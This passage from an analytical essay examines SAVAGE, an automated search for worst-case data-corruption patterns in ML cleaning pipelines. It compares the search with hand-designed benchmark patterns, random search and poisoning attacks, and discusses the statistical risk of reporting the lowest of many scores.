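| 36 | 2.7 | 0.71 |
| 41 | 13.1 | 0.69 |
| 44 | 14.9 | 0.66 |

The candidate 36 is too close to the unsuccessful trial at 32, so TPE picks 44. This is the most harmful limit of all, because it excludes the 41-year-old and still covers patient 1, who is 45. In the next round, the harmful group contains only 44, and 40 joins the milder group. If the new candidates are 42, 46 and 49, TPE tries 46 because it has the highest ratio. But that limit leaves out patient 1, and F1 returns to 0.75. This result lowers the ratio for limits around 46 in later rounds.

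TPE is not guaranteed to find the worst setting, although a variant that sometimes picks a candidate at random is. According to Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, TPE favours settings that will probably beat the current threshold, however slightly, so it tends to search close to its earlier successes. The formula for $\gamma$ also matters. In Watanabe's experiments on a standard test function, TPE found the best region after around 100 trials with one formula and around 500 with another. Other black-box optimisers, such as the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II, could replace TPE, but they can also miss bad settings. So even leaving aside noise in the scores, the model can do at least as badly as its SAVAGE score, and the true minimum may be lower.

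### Making the search affordable

Every trial retrains the pipeline, so SAVAGE saves time by running fewer trials or cheaper ones.

Two rules reduce the number of trials when searching for missing values. The pattern must depend on the damaged column itself, and it must also depend on the label. Zhu and colleagues expect such patterns to change both the mix of visible values and the relationship between the features and the label. At the clinic, imputation turns every blank into "no", so a blank distorts the table only if the patient's true answer was "yes". It weakens the link between family history and diabetes only if that patient is also diabetic. With these rules, the clinic's search would start with family history and diagnosis together and find the worst case immediately. It would never test the pattern based on family history and age, which does the same damage and might be easier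 to believe.

Some automated cleaning tools are slow because they try many repairs or models before choosing one, so part of the search can run on a faster pipeline instead. For four of these tools (H2O, BoostClean, AutoSklearn and Diffprep), Zhu and colleagues searched over columns using a faster pipeline with an iterative imputer, which predicts each column's missing values from the other columns. They then kept the worst set of columns fixed and tuned only the thresholds and probabilities on the slow tool.

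On a sample of 30,000 US mortgage applications from the HMDA dataset, the search with the stand-in took about 10 minutes on a 16-core machine. Tuning added 13 seconds for H2O, 2.5 minutes for BoostClean, 6 minutes for AutoSklearn and 14 minutes for Diffprep. Zhu and colleagues report a total of under 20 minutes even for Diffprep, but their timings for that tool add up to 24 minutes. Searching directly on Diffprep took more than three hours, so the stand-in saves a lot of time by either total.

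A pattern found with one pipeline might miss the weak points of another. To check, Zhu and colleagues ran the full search directly on BoostClean and H2O, and the AUC differed by less than 0.01 from the result with the borrowed columns. This is good evidence that the borrowed columns work for these two tools, though H2O is an easy case because it mostly fills in the mean and rescales the columns, much like the simple imputers. They don't report the same check for AutoSklearn or for the AUC on Diffprep, where a direct search might find a more harmful pattern.

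Search time grows in proportion to the number of rows, so Zhu and colleagues estimated that searching all 3.2 million rows of the HMDA dataset would take 17.8 hours. They instead searched a 1% sample, which took under 20 minutes, and applied every pattern from that search to the full data. The scores on the sample and the full table were close for all four types of model they tried, and the search found patterns that lowered AUC on the full data by more than 0.15. The shortcut works for big tables because 1% of HMDA is still about 32,000 rows, but it would leave only nine people in the India Diabetes data.

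These savings partly address the objection that a search takes too much compute for a benchmark as large as Shades-of-Null. Someone could search once on a fast imputer and tune the result for each slow one. The damage to the data would then be similar across imputers, but no longer identical.

### Comparing the search with random choice

A complicated search is worth running only if a simple one does worse. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) argued that random search is the natural baseline and showed that it is stronger than people expect. When used to tune a type of neural network with 32 settings, it matched a careful mix of manual and grid search on four of seven datasets and beat it on one. Random search does well because only a few settings matter on any given dataset, and every random trial tests a new value of each of those few.

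Zhu and colleagues compared beam search with the worst of 100 randomly chosen dependency graphs. They used logistic regression on the Adult income dataset, with a 50% budget. Both methods used TPE to tune the thresholds and probabilities, so the difference in their results comes from the choice of columns.

| Cleaning method | AUC, worst of 100 random graphs | AUC, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Mean imputer | 0.80 | 0.39 |
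| Median imputer | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Iterative imputer | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| KNN imputer (copies from similar rows) | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| H2O | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Diffprep | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| BoostClean | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| AutoSklearn | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Beam search lowered the AUC further than random search did in all eight cases, with a difference of 0.13 for the KNN imputer and at least 0.27 for the rest. In six cases the AUC ended below 0.5, so the model ranked people worse than guessing would. The results are averages over five runs with different random seeds, and some varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 0.14 for beam search with the mean imputer and 0.15 for random search with H2O, but neither is large enough to account for the gap between the two searches.

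A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of trials, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how many graphs beam search tuned. Their HMDA timings give a rough idea. For the four imputers, the search over columns took 14 to 20 times as long as tuning a single graph, which suggests a few dozen graphs at most if the program tuned them one at a time, and more if it tuned several in parallel. Beam search probably didn't do better simply by trying far more graphs than the other method. The paper also doesn't specify whether the random graphs had to include the damaged column and the label. If they didn't, part of beam search's advantage comes from requiring both, rather than from the search itself.

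Zhu and colleagues also tested TPE against random settings by tuning 20 randomly chosen graphs both ways. TPE found more harmful settings, most clearly on the most harmful graphs. However, good tuning can't make up for a bad choice of columns, since the random graphs in the Adult comparison were also tuned with TPE.

### Comparing the search with data poisoning

Data poisoning is a stronger baseline than random corruption because it is designed to do damage. Zhu and colleagues tested two methods, Back-Gradient and Gradient Cancelling, which use a model's gradients to alter training records so that the model gets worse. (A gradient shows how a small change to an input would change the result.) They again used the Adult data and cleaned it with BoostClean, and SAVAGE could only remove values. The random baseline is the worst of 100 attempts. All figures are AUC.

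| Model and budget | Random damage | Back-Gradient | Gradient Cancelling | SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 10% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression, 30% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression, 50% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Neural network, 10% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Neural network, 30% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Neural network, 50% | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

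With a logistic regression, SAVAGE's advantage is greatest at small budgets and nearly gone at 50%. With a neural network, it remains large throughout.

Blanks placed by SAVAGE's readable rule do more harm than the carefully computed changes of existing poisoning attacks. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how those attacks choose their targets. The attacks mainly optimize what to write and often pick the rows at random, whereas SAVAGE is designed to find the right rows. The attacks also need gradients, which a cleaning tool such as BoostClean doesn't supply. But a poisoner who may write anything into a record could write the value that the imputer would have filled in, and so copy most of what SAVAGE does. The best possible poisoning attack should therefore be about as harmful or more so. The comparison is better evidence that choosing the right rows matters than that poisoning is weak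 in general.

Another attack, SubPop, does choose a group, and adds mislabelled records to it to harm the model's predictions for that group. Zhu and colleagues picked 20 groups at random from Adult and used SAVAGE to place the same number of label errors so as to minimise each group's AUC. In more than 90% of cases, SAVAGE lowered the AUC by over twice as much as SubPop did. SubPop always puts the errors inside the group it targets, but the most damaging errors were often in other people's records. This result suggests that damaging women's records, the natural way to test how a model treats women, can miss the worst case for them.

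### How rare the harmful patterns are

Zhu and colleagues tested every possible dependency graph on one dataset, Employee, which has about 4,700 rows and records who resigned. With H2O as the cleaning tool and missing values in a single column, there were 5,619 graphs. They tuned each one with the inner search and recorded how much AUC the model lost.

| AUC lost | All graphs | Graphs that use both the damaged column and the label |
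|---|---|---|
| Under 0.08 | 4,885 | 1,250 |
| 0.08 to 0.16 | 514 | 375 |
| 0.16 to 0.24 | 204 | 128 |
| 0.24 or more | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 5,619 | 1,769 |

The two pruning rules removed 69% of the graphs and none of the worst 16. Both ingredients were therefore necessary for the greatest harm on this dataset, but far from sufficient, since 71% of the graphs that had both lowered performance by less than 0.08. The rules also discarded 76 of the 220 graphs that lowered performance by at least 0.16. A user who rejects the worst patterns as unrealistic might have wanted to see those 76.

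The census records only the harm that TPE found, and TPE may have missed more harmful settings. If a range can cover a whole column, it can exclude nobody, so adding a column to a rule should never reduce the harm the rule can do. A perfect tuner would therefore find every extension of a harmful graph at least as harmful. Unless the worst 16 were already the longest rules allowed, some of the apparently mild graphs must contain harmful settings that TPE missed. The count of 4,885 is best treated as an upper limit on the number of mild graphs.

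If someone drew graphs uniformly at random, the chance that $n$ draws would include at least one of the worst 16 is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{16}{5619}\right)^{n}$$

The chance of finding at least one of these 16 graphs among the 5,619 is 1.4% with five random draws and 25% with 100. The chance of finding a graph that lowers AUC by at least 0.16 is 98% with 100 draws. Random search would therefore have done fairly well on the Employee data, at least with TPE to tune each draw. On Adult, the worst of 100 random graphs left the mean imputer's AUC at 0.80, not far below the 0.85 that a logistic regression had under random damage. The share of harmful graphs evidently varies between datasets and cleaning methods, and 16 in 5,619 applies to only one combination.

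These odds don't describe a human designer either, because experts don't draw uniformly. They pick columns that matter to the model and groups they have reason to worry about, which should raise their chances. Someone who knew to include the damaged column and the label would be choosing from 1,769 graphs, and five random draws from those would have a 4.4% chance of including one of the worst 16. But expertise can also lead people away from the worst cases. In all 16 graphs, whose values go missing depends on the label. Designers who never use the label that way, as in the diabetes rules of Shades-of-Null, could not have found any of them, however many patterns they wrote.

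## Hand-designed and searched patterns compared on the same data

Zhu and colleagues compared their search with hand-designed benchmark patterns on only one dataset, India Diabetes. They took a Shades-of-Null scenario in which values are missing not at random (MNAR) in the training data and completely at random (MCAR) in the test data, and ran SAVAGE to find the training pattern that gave the lowest F1. They considered this scenario the benchmark's closest match to their usual set-up, in which the test data has no errors.

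| Error budget | F1, hand-designed pattern | F1, searched pattern |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

At a 10% budget, the searched pattern lowered the model's F1 by 0.14, twice as much as the hand-designed pattern (0.07). At a 30% budget, the searched pattern lowered F1 by 0.59, more than seven times as much as the hand-designed pattern, whose effect had barely grown (0.08).

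An F1 of 0.36 is very low for this dataset. About 29% of the participants have diabetes, so diagnosing each patient by coin toss would score about 0.37, and diagnosing everyone with diabetes would score 0.45. If the test data has the same share of diabetics, the model detects between 22% of them (with no false alarms) and 75% (with a false alarm for every healthy person). At an F1 of 0.87, it detects at least 77%.

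Zhu and colleagues also checked that they weren't comparing their worst pattern with the benchmark's best. A footnote in their paper says that Shades-of-Null tested five patterns and reported the highest F1, so Zhu and colleagues examined all five. None gave an F1 below 0.86. Reporting only the highest F1 therefore explains at most 0.02 of the gap, and the remaining gap is at least 0.05 at the smaller budget and 0.50 at the larger one. They don't list the five patterns, and it isn't obvious which they mean, since Arif Khan and colleagues give seven rules for this dataset.

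### The pattern the search found

The searched rule removes values from people who have diabetes, no family history of it, and at most two pregnancies (men presumably count as having had none). The Shades-of-Null rule for family history mostly removes "yes" answers, because people may prefer not to disclose them. A designer thinking about privacy would have little reason to target people whose answer is "no", as the searched rule does.

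Zhu and colleagues don't name the column that loses its values. SAVAGE normally requires the damaged column to appear in the rule, so the column is probably family history or the number of pregnancies.

They also print only this one rule, next to the 10% result, and don't say whether it also produced the 30% result. If it did, it can't have used its whole budget. Arif Khan and colleagues train on 633 rows, so a 30% budget covers 190. Only about 184 of the 633 rows would belong to diabetics, and the rule excludes every diabetic with a family history. The hand-designed patterns spread their blanks over four columns, so 190 damaged rows could contain as many as 760 blanks. The searched pattern probably did far more harm with far fewer missing values.

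### How much the label adds

In the ten-patient clinic, the model failed when the blanks fell on patients with both a family history and diabetes. We can separate the effect of the feature's value from the effect of the diagnosis with a larger invented table of 1,000 people, 500 with a disease (the positives) and 500 without it (the negatives). The table has one feature, $X$, which is 1 for 400 of the positives and 100 of the negatives, and 0 for everyone else. For each value of $X$, the model predicts the disease if more than half of the people recorded with that value have it. When trained on complete data, the model classifies 80% of people correctly.

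We blank 300 values of $X$ in the training table and fill each gap with the most common remaining value, or with 0 if there is a tie. The counts below are averages when the rule for choosing which values to blank involves chance.

| Whose values go missing | Recorded as 1 (positives / negatives) | Recorded as 0 (positives / negatives) | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 400 / 100 | 100 / 400 | 80% |
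| Anyone's, at random | 280 / 70 | 220 / 430 | 80% |
| People with $X=1$ | 160 / 40 | 340 / 460 | 80% |
| Positives, whatever their $X$ | 160 / 100 | 340 / 400 | 80% |
| Positives with $X=1$ | 100 / 100 | 400 / 400 | 50% |

Blanking entries based only on their value is a textbook MNAR rule. The people recorded as 0 now include 300 whose true value is 1, which raises that group's disease rate from 20% to 42.5%, still less than half. The disease rate among people recorded as 1 doesn't change, because the rule removed the same proportion of ill and healthy people from that group. A rule that uses only the diagnosis brings the two groups' disease rates closer together, to 62% and 46%, but the model still works.

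When the rule uses both conditions, half of each group has the disease. $X$ no longer distinguishes the classes, so the model predicts "healthy" for everyone and is right half the time. SAVAGE's pruning rules require the same two conditions.

A small increase in the budget can cause a sudden loss of accuracy. With 100, 200 or even 299 blanks among positives with $X=1$, accuracy stays at 80%. It falls to 50% at 300 blanks and to 20% at 301, because $X=1$ now predicts health and $X=0$ predicts disease. Before that drop, the share of positives among people recorded as 1 had already fallen from 80% to 75% with 100 blanks and 67% with 200, without changing accuracy. A benchmark that tested this rule only at 10% and 20% would therefore show perfect robustness. The diabetes model, with its many features, has no such sharp threshold, but a modest loss at 10% followed by a collapse at 30% is what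 one would expect from this type of damage.

### Sixteen intact columns

The invented model has only one feature, whereas the diabetes model has 17. If the search damaged a single column, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the other 16 were complete in the training data. Arif Khan and colleagues found that models on this dataset do well even when an imputer gets almost every missing categorical answer wrong. A model that ignored the damaged column should therefore have an F1 much higher than 0.36. For F1 to fall that far, the model must have learned something false from the damaged column and relied on it more than on the others.

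Suppose the column is family history. If the imputer fills the gaps with "no", it restores the true answers and does no harm. If it fills them with "yes", nearly every diabetic in the training data appears to have a family history, and the model learns to classify people without one as non-diabetic. It then misses diabetics in the test data who have no family history.

The filled-in value can also reveal the diagnosis. Some imputers use a separate "unknown" category, or an average that no real patient could have, such as 0.4 pregnancies. Under the searched rule, every blank belongs to a diabetic, so the model can learn to associate the filled-in value with diabetes. That association doesn't hold in the test data, where blanks occur at random.

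The invented table shows how large this effect can be. If we blank $X$ for all 400 positives with $X=1$ and record each blank as "unknown", the model learns to predict disease for "unknown" and health for both 0 and 1. Accuracy then *rises* from 80% to 90% if the same rule produces the gaps in the test data, but is 50% if the test data is complete or has gaps at random. So the harm from a label-dependent pattern can depend entirely on whether the same gaps appear after training. Models trained with the hand-designed patterns lost little performance under the same change from MNAR to MCAR, because the blanks carried almost no information about the diagnosis for the model to learn.

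Either explanation would fit the result, and they call for different remedies. Knowing which column was damaged and which imputer was used would probably be enough to choose between them.

### Wider rules or a better search?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that prior work is "overly optimistic". The benchmark's scores are about right for the patterns it used, since the check of all five found nothing much lower. But one counterexample is enough to refute the broader belief that a pipeline which scores 0.87 under these patterns can cope with 30% missing training values in general. Arif Khan and colleagues come close to asserting this belief when they describe nearly all their imputers as robust to high missing rates. Their main purpose, though, is to compare imputers, and a low score for one pipeline doesn't show that any comparison was wrong. The experiment also covers only one scenario on the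 smallest of the benchmark's seven datasets, which is a narrow basis for judging prior work as a whole.

It is also unclear what the designers did wrong. The searched pattern differs from theirs in what the rules allow, because it may use the diagnosis, and in who picked it, because a program did. Only two of the four combinations have a score at the 30% budget:

| | Rules that ignore the label | Rules that may use the label |
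|---|---|---|
| People choose the pattern | 0.87 | not tested |
| A search chooses the pattern | not tested | 0.36 |

Write $h$ for the pattern that people chose, $H$ for all the patterns they could have written under their own rules, and $M$ for the set that SAVAGE searched. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$s(h) - \min_{c \in M} s(c) = \Big[s(h) - \min_{c \in H} s(c)\Big] + \Big[\min_{c \in H} s(c) - \min_{c \in M} s(c)\Big]$$

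The first bracketed term is the harm that people overlooked within their own rules, and the second is the extra harm possible under the wider rules. The experiment estimates only their sum, 0.51.

Benchmark designers need to know how much of the drop in F1 comes from using the diagnosis and how much comes from the search. If a hand-written rule that uses the diagnosis also lowered F1 to about 0.4, they could fix most of the problem by adding that rule to their list. If a search that couldn't use the diagnosis lowered F1 to 0.4, they would have missed serious harm from the kinds of corruption they thought they had covered, and they would need a search. If F1 stayed near 0.85 in both cases, the collapse would require both a rule that uses the diagnosis and a program to find the right one.

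The hand-written control would be easy to run. The existing MNAR rules divide the answers in each of four columns into two groups, such as "yes" and "no" for family history. Combining each of these eight groups with each diagnosis gives 16 rules. One of them removes "no" answers on family history from diabetics, which is the searched pattern without the condition on pregnancies. A person could write all 16 rules in an afternoon without knowing which would be most damaging.

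Results from a search that can't use the label are harder to interpret, because another column can stand in for the label. In the invented table, suppose that 90% of positives and 10% of negatives take a medicine, regardless of their $X$, and that the model doesn't see the medicine column. A rule that blanks $X$ for people with $X=1$ who take the medicine blanks 36 positives for every negative. It reverses the model's predictions after 318 blanks, compared with 301 for the rule that uses the diagnosis. A low score from the restricted search could therefore come from a rule that in effect depends on the diagnosis. If the model did see the medicine column, it could predict the disease from it and would lose much less. The restricted search should also be limited to one condition per rule, as the designers were. Otherwise the comparison would still combine the effect of wider rules with that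 of a better search.

Results on other datasets add a little evidence. On Adult, the corruption found by beam search did far more harm than those from 100 randomly chosen dependency graphs. If the random graphs could include the label, then allowing a wide range of patterns was not enough to cause that harm, and most of it came from choosing the pattern carefully. An expert would probably choose better than chance, though.

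The census of graphs on the Employee data comes closer to a search barred from using the label. The 16 worst graphs, which lowered AUC by at least 0.24, all used the label, but how much the label contributed is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues don't report how far the drops exceeded 0.24. Some graphs that the pruning rules rejected came close to that figure, but these may include graphs that use the label and leave out the damaged column.

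### Harder patterns without a search

People can write more demanding patterns when they set out to. Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, did so for graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items, such as air-quality sensors near each other or patients with similar test results. Researchers in this field mostly blank features at random. Ferrini and colleagues added three rules:

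- Columns that carry more information about the label lose more values, but within a column every value is equally likely to go missing.
- Unusually high values are more likely to go missing, as when patients withhold an abnormal result.
- Values that point to an item's true class are more likely to go missing, as when people with heart disease don't disclose that they smoke.

The last rule depends on both the value and the label, so it resembles the missing hand-written control. To apply it, Ferrini and colleagues train a decision tree to recognise each class and note which feature values lead the tree to that class. They then remove those values more often from items in that class. A program identifies the values, but it doesn't search for the pattern that most reduces the tested model's performance.

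They tested ten methods on four datasets at increasing rates of missing values, using the same rule to blank values in training and testing. They summarised each curve of F1 against missing rate by the area under it. (This area is unrelated to the AUC used for classifiers elsewhere.) Compared with uniform random blanking, the label-dependent rule lowered the area in 18 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, raised it in 18 and left it unchanged in four. The area for one method, GOODIE, fell from 0.75 to 0.47 on a dataset of patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease. None of the other nine methods lost more than 0.06 on any dataset.

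Label dependence on its own is evidently not a recipe for collapse. Ferrini and colleagues prove a result that helps to explain why. Let $I(Y;X)$ be the mutual information between labels and features, meaning how much the features reduce uncertainty about the labels, and let $\tilde{X}$ be the features with their gaps marked. If, given the features, the gaps don't depend on the label, then

$$I(Y;\tilde{X}) - I(Y;X) \le 0,$$

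so blanking can only lose information. If the gaps do depend on the label, this guarantee disappears, and the gaps can add information, as they did when accuracy rose to 90% in the invented table.

The results changed when the gaps in the test data followed a different rule from those in the training data. Ferrini and colleagues trained models on data with 50% of values missing under the rule for high values, then tested them on data with values missing at random. In most cases, the models did worse with 25% missing at random than with 50% missing under the rule they had trained on. Training with the label-dependent rule gave similar results. The diabetes experiment has the same mismatch, which is probably part of why the searched pattern did so much damage.

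A result from Ferrini and colleagues complicates the idea that the gaps themselves mislead models. A method they propose fills gaps with zeros and gives the model a flag for each missing value. They expected it to be especially vulnerable to a change in the rule for which values go missing, since it can learn from the flags, yet it stayed among the best methods. Their rule makes some values more likely to go missing but lets others go missing too, so a flag is only weak evidence about the class, whereas under the searched diabetes rule a blank in the training data always means diabetes.

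The rule that did the most consistent harm removes more data from the informative columns, regardless of any individual's label or values. It lowered the area in 37 of the 40 cases. The largest drop was 0.28, when the method FairAC fell from 0.86 to 0.58 on a power-grid dataset. Shades-of-Null, by contrast, damages its four chosen columns at similar overall rates. A designer could make the benchmark harder by concentrating the damage on the most informative columns, without using the label in the rule or running a search.

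The choice of dataset can also make models look more robust than they are. Ferrini and colleagues call conclusions from the field's standard datasets "overly optimistic". In Cora, a network of research papers, the features record which words each paper contains, and 98.7% of the entries are zero. A method called PCFI scored an F1 of 0.88 on Cora with complete data and 0.86 with 90% of the entries missing at random. Since a missing entry was almost certainly a zero, losing it removes at most about 0.1 bits of information, compared with a full bit if zeros and ones were equally common. On the four datasets with denser features, performance usually began to fall at much lower rates of missing data. A search over corruption patterns wouldn't reveal that the dataset was making a model look robust. Dataset choice can't explain the gap between 0.87 and 0.36 in the diabetes comparison, though, because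 both scores come from the same dataset.

### Other differences between the two set-ups

The comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same pipeline, but Zhu and colleagues don't name the imputer or the model they used on the diabetes data. Their wording suggests that they took the 0.88 and 0.87 from the benchmark's published results. In the main text of that study, the results for this dataset with 10% and 30% of training values missing come from a random forest, which averages many decision trees. If the searched pattern was tested on a different model, some of the gap is due to the difference in models.

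That share could be considerable. On the Adult data with a 30% budget, Zhu and colleagues found that the best and worst cleaning methods differed in AUC by 0.1 for a random forest, 0.2 for a single decision tree and 0.3 for a neural network. Random forests were generally the most robust of these models. Whether 0.86 and 0.36 can be compared directly may depend on what "examined" means in the footnote about the five patterns. The comparison is like for like if Zhu and colleagues reran all five in their own pipeline, but it may not be if they took the scores from the benchmark's results.

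The gaps in the test data raise a similar question. In the benchmark's random-forest experiment, 30% of the test data has gaps regardless of the training rate. Zhu and colleagues don't report the rate in their own test data, or the score of a model trained on complete data and tested with gaps. If Arif Khan and colleagues are right that test gaps hurt more than training gaps, some of the fall from 0.95 to 0.87 must come from the test data alone. Even if the hand-designed training damage had no effect, the searched pattern would still account for a loss of 0.51. This uncertainty therefore affects how harmless the hand-designed patterns look, but it can't explain the difference between them and the searched pattern.

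Both teams have published their code, so anyone can check the damaged column, the imputer, the model and the test gaps, and then run the missing controls. The controls would run quickly with a simple imputer. Filling in the median or the most common value takes about a hundredth of a second on the diabetes data, so training the model would take up almost all of the search time. The benchmark's stronger imputers are much slower. Miss-forest takes nearly two minutes per run on this dataset and auto-ml more than half an hour, so 1,000 trials would take about 31 hours with miss-forest and over three weeks with auto-ml.

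## Checking that the gap does not come from the search itself

Anyone who reruns the diabetes comparison has to rule out two other explanations before attributing the damage to the searched pattern. The two kinds of pattern may have been tested under different conditions, or the search may have selected a score that was low partly by chance.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The hand-designed corruptions and the automated search need the same limit on errors, measured in the same unit. Tables with the same number of damaged rows can have very different numbers of empty cells, so the simplest solution is to run the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of damaged rows and once with equal numbers of empty cells. The experimenter should also count the damage in the actual tables, because SAVAGE limits only the expected number of damaged rows. In the diabetes study, matching the number of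 empty cells would probably widen the gap.

The conditions in training and testing have to match too. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026) does this for imputation methods. Its main setting uses the same missing rate in training and testing, either 10% or 50%, and changes only the mechanism. It treats complete test data as a separate setting and takes its reference score from a model trained on complete data. For corruption patterns, the experimenter should also create the gaps in the test data once and test every model on the same table.

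The pipeline has to match as well, including how the model's settings are chosen. Arif Khan and colleagues tune each model after imputation. For a random forest, they vary the number of trees, their depth and the smallest group a tree may split. Zhu and colleagues specify the model parameters in their code, which suggests that they keep them fixed. Tuning on damaged data could reduce or increase the harm, so if only one of the models is tuned, part of the gap between them may come from the tuning.

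A random baseline should get as many pipeline runs as the search. In the comparison with data poisoning, Zhu and colleagues gave random damage 100 runs, but they don't report how many SAVAGE used. A search that tunes 48 sets of columns with 100 tries each would need 4,800 runs. If none of the 100 random runs falls below a certain score, we can still be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of random runs would, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. Severe damage would then be rare under random choice, but a systematic fault could still cause it every day.

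Finally, the searched pattern should be compared with the worst hand-designed pattern. If it were compared with the average or the least harmful one, the search would appear to do better even if it had only rediscovered the worst pattern on the list. Zhu and colleagues made the comparison with the worst pattern for the diabetes data. But picking the worst of five patterns is itself a small search, so its score has the same defect as the score from a large search, to a lesser degree.

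### Why the lowest of many scores is too low

Suppose someone tries 100 patterns that are all equally harmful. Under each one, the model's true accuracy is 0.88, meaning it would be correct for 88% of future patients. On a limited test set, the 100 measured accuracies scatter around 0.88. The lowest will be below 0.88, and its pattern will appear to be the worst even though it is no more harmful than the other 99.

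SAVAGE is open to this error. In Zhu and colleagues' pseudocode, the searches over columns and thresholds both take the test set as input and return the pattern with the lowest score on it. The paper doesn't describe holding back other data for the final score. Unless the code does something the paper leaves out, the F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.36 come from the same patients whose results guided the search. Zhu and colleagues repeat their experiments with five random seeds, but averaging the runs doesn't help if each one reports its own lowest score, because all five scores would be too low.

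How large could the error be? Arif Khan and colleagues trained on 633 of the 905 participants, which leaves 272 for testing. The standard error of an accuracy of 0.88 is then

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{272}} \approx 0.020$$

The lowest of 100 independent scores lies on average 2.5 standard errors below the true value, at 0.83. (Zhu and colleagues don't state how they split the data. If they tested on a fifth of it, 181 people, the standard error would be 0.024 and the lowest score would average 0.82.)

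F1 is noisier than accuracy because it ignores the healthy people whom the model classifies correctly. If missed diabetics and false alarms are equally common, its standard error is roughly

$$\sigma_{F_1} \approx \sqrt{\frac{F_1(1-F_1)(1-F_1/2)}{n_+}}$$

where $n_+$ is the number of diabetics in the test set. With 79 diabetics and an F1 of 0.88, this comes to 0.027, and the lowest of 100 independent scores averages 0.81.

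The scores in a real search aren't independent, because every model faces the same patients. If the test set happens to contain many hard cases, all the scores fall together, and that shared bad luck doesn't make one pattern look worse than another. For scores with a correlation of $\rho$ and a true value of $s$, the average lowest score among $k$ is about

$$s - a_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $a_k$ is 1.5 for ten tries, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A correlation of 0.75 halves the effect. For accuracy, this means that for about 14 of the 272 patients, one of any two models is right and the other wrong. The table is an illustration in which every pattern has a true score of 0.88.

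| Patterns tried | Lowest accuracy, independent scores | Lowest accuracy, correlation 0.75 | Lowest F1, independent scores | Lowest F1, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

At the 10% budget, F1 was 0.88 under the benchmark's corruptions and 0.81 under the worst pattern the search found. If the search tried a hundred equally harmful patterns with independent scores, chance alone would produce the whole gap. If the scores had a correlation of 0.75, chance would produce about half of it. The real correlation and the number of tries are unknown, so the result at 10% is weak evidence that the search found a more harmful pattern than the benchmark's.

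At 30%, the fall from 0.87 to 0.36 is too large to come from selection alone. It is about 18 standard errors, and even a trillion independent tries would reach only about seven by chance. Selection may still have exaggerated the fall. F1 scores in this lower range have a standard error of about 0.05, so if the search had chosen among 100 equally harmful patterns with independent scores, the true F1 would be about 0.48, which is still almost 0.4 below 0.87.

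When the test set is large, picking the worst of many tries lowers the score very little by luck. The Adult dataset has about 45,000 rows. If a fifth of them are used for testing, an accuracy of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.004, and luck would make the worst of 5,000 tries only about 0.014 lower. AUC should behave similarly at this size, so selection can't explain why SAVAGE brought the AUC down to 0.58 on Adult at a 10% budget.

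### Evidence from hyperparameter tuning

People who tune hyperparameters have the same problem in reverse, because they try many model settings and keep the one with the best validation score. SAVAGE borrows its optimiser from this field. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies to find out how often further tuning had made the true result worse. They call this overtuning and measure it as the test error of the final setting minus the lowest test error of any setting that ranked first on validation earlier in the run.

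Among runs in which tuning made any noticeable improvement, about 60% showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the final choice did worse on new data than the first setting tried. The rate of overtuning varied widely between studies, from almost none in one to more than half of the runs in two others.

These figures don't carry over directly to corruption searches. Tuning mainly uses validation scores to rank settings, so Schneider and colleagues care less about the difference between validation and test scores, which they call meta-overfitting. In a worst-case search, the lowest score is the published result, so meta-overfitting is the main worry.

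The earlier studies of meta-overfitting that Schneider and colleagues review partly disagree. Fabris and Freitas studied 17 datasets and found it prevalent in those with 1,000 rows or fewer, a range that includes India Diabetes, but found no significant link with the number of tries. Schröder and colleagues found such a link on 64 datasets for Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods that includes SAVAGE's optimiser, and found more meta-overfitting there than with random search. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in Kaggle competitions, where entrants repeatedly test against the same public data. Given these mixed results, each study needs to measure the effect, but it is not a reason to dismiss searched patterns in general.

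### Searching on one split and reporting on another

The remedy is to score the chosen pattern on people who played no part in choosing it:

1. Divide the data into a training set, a search set and a reporting set.
2. Search for the pattern with the lowest score on the search set.
3. Freeze the pattern, including its thresholds and probabilities.
4. Apply it to the training data many times with fresh random numbers, retrain the model each time, and record the mean and spread of the scores on the reporting set.
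5. Choose the worst hand-designed pattern on the search set as well, and treat it in the same way.
6. Repeat everything with other random splits.

Step 3 is possible because SAVAGE outputs a readable rule rather than a set of poisoned records, which would be specific to one table. A rule such as "Blank this column for diabetics with no family history" can be applied to any table with the same columns.

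SAVAGE chooses between sets of columns using single reruns, which introduces a separate kind of luck that redrawing the damage removes. The number of redraws needed depends on how much the scores vary. Templ (2026), in *Benchmarking imputation methods with makeMissing() and evaluation()*, advises 200 for a stable ranking of imputation methods and calls three "a smoke test, not evidence". If single runs had a standard deviation of 0.14, as SAVAGE's results did with the mean imputer on Adult, the standard error would be 0.06 for an average of five runs and 0.01 for an average of 200. Two hundred runs of one frozen pattern also take far less computation than the search that found it.

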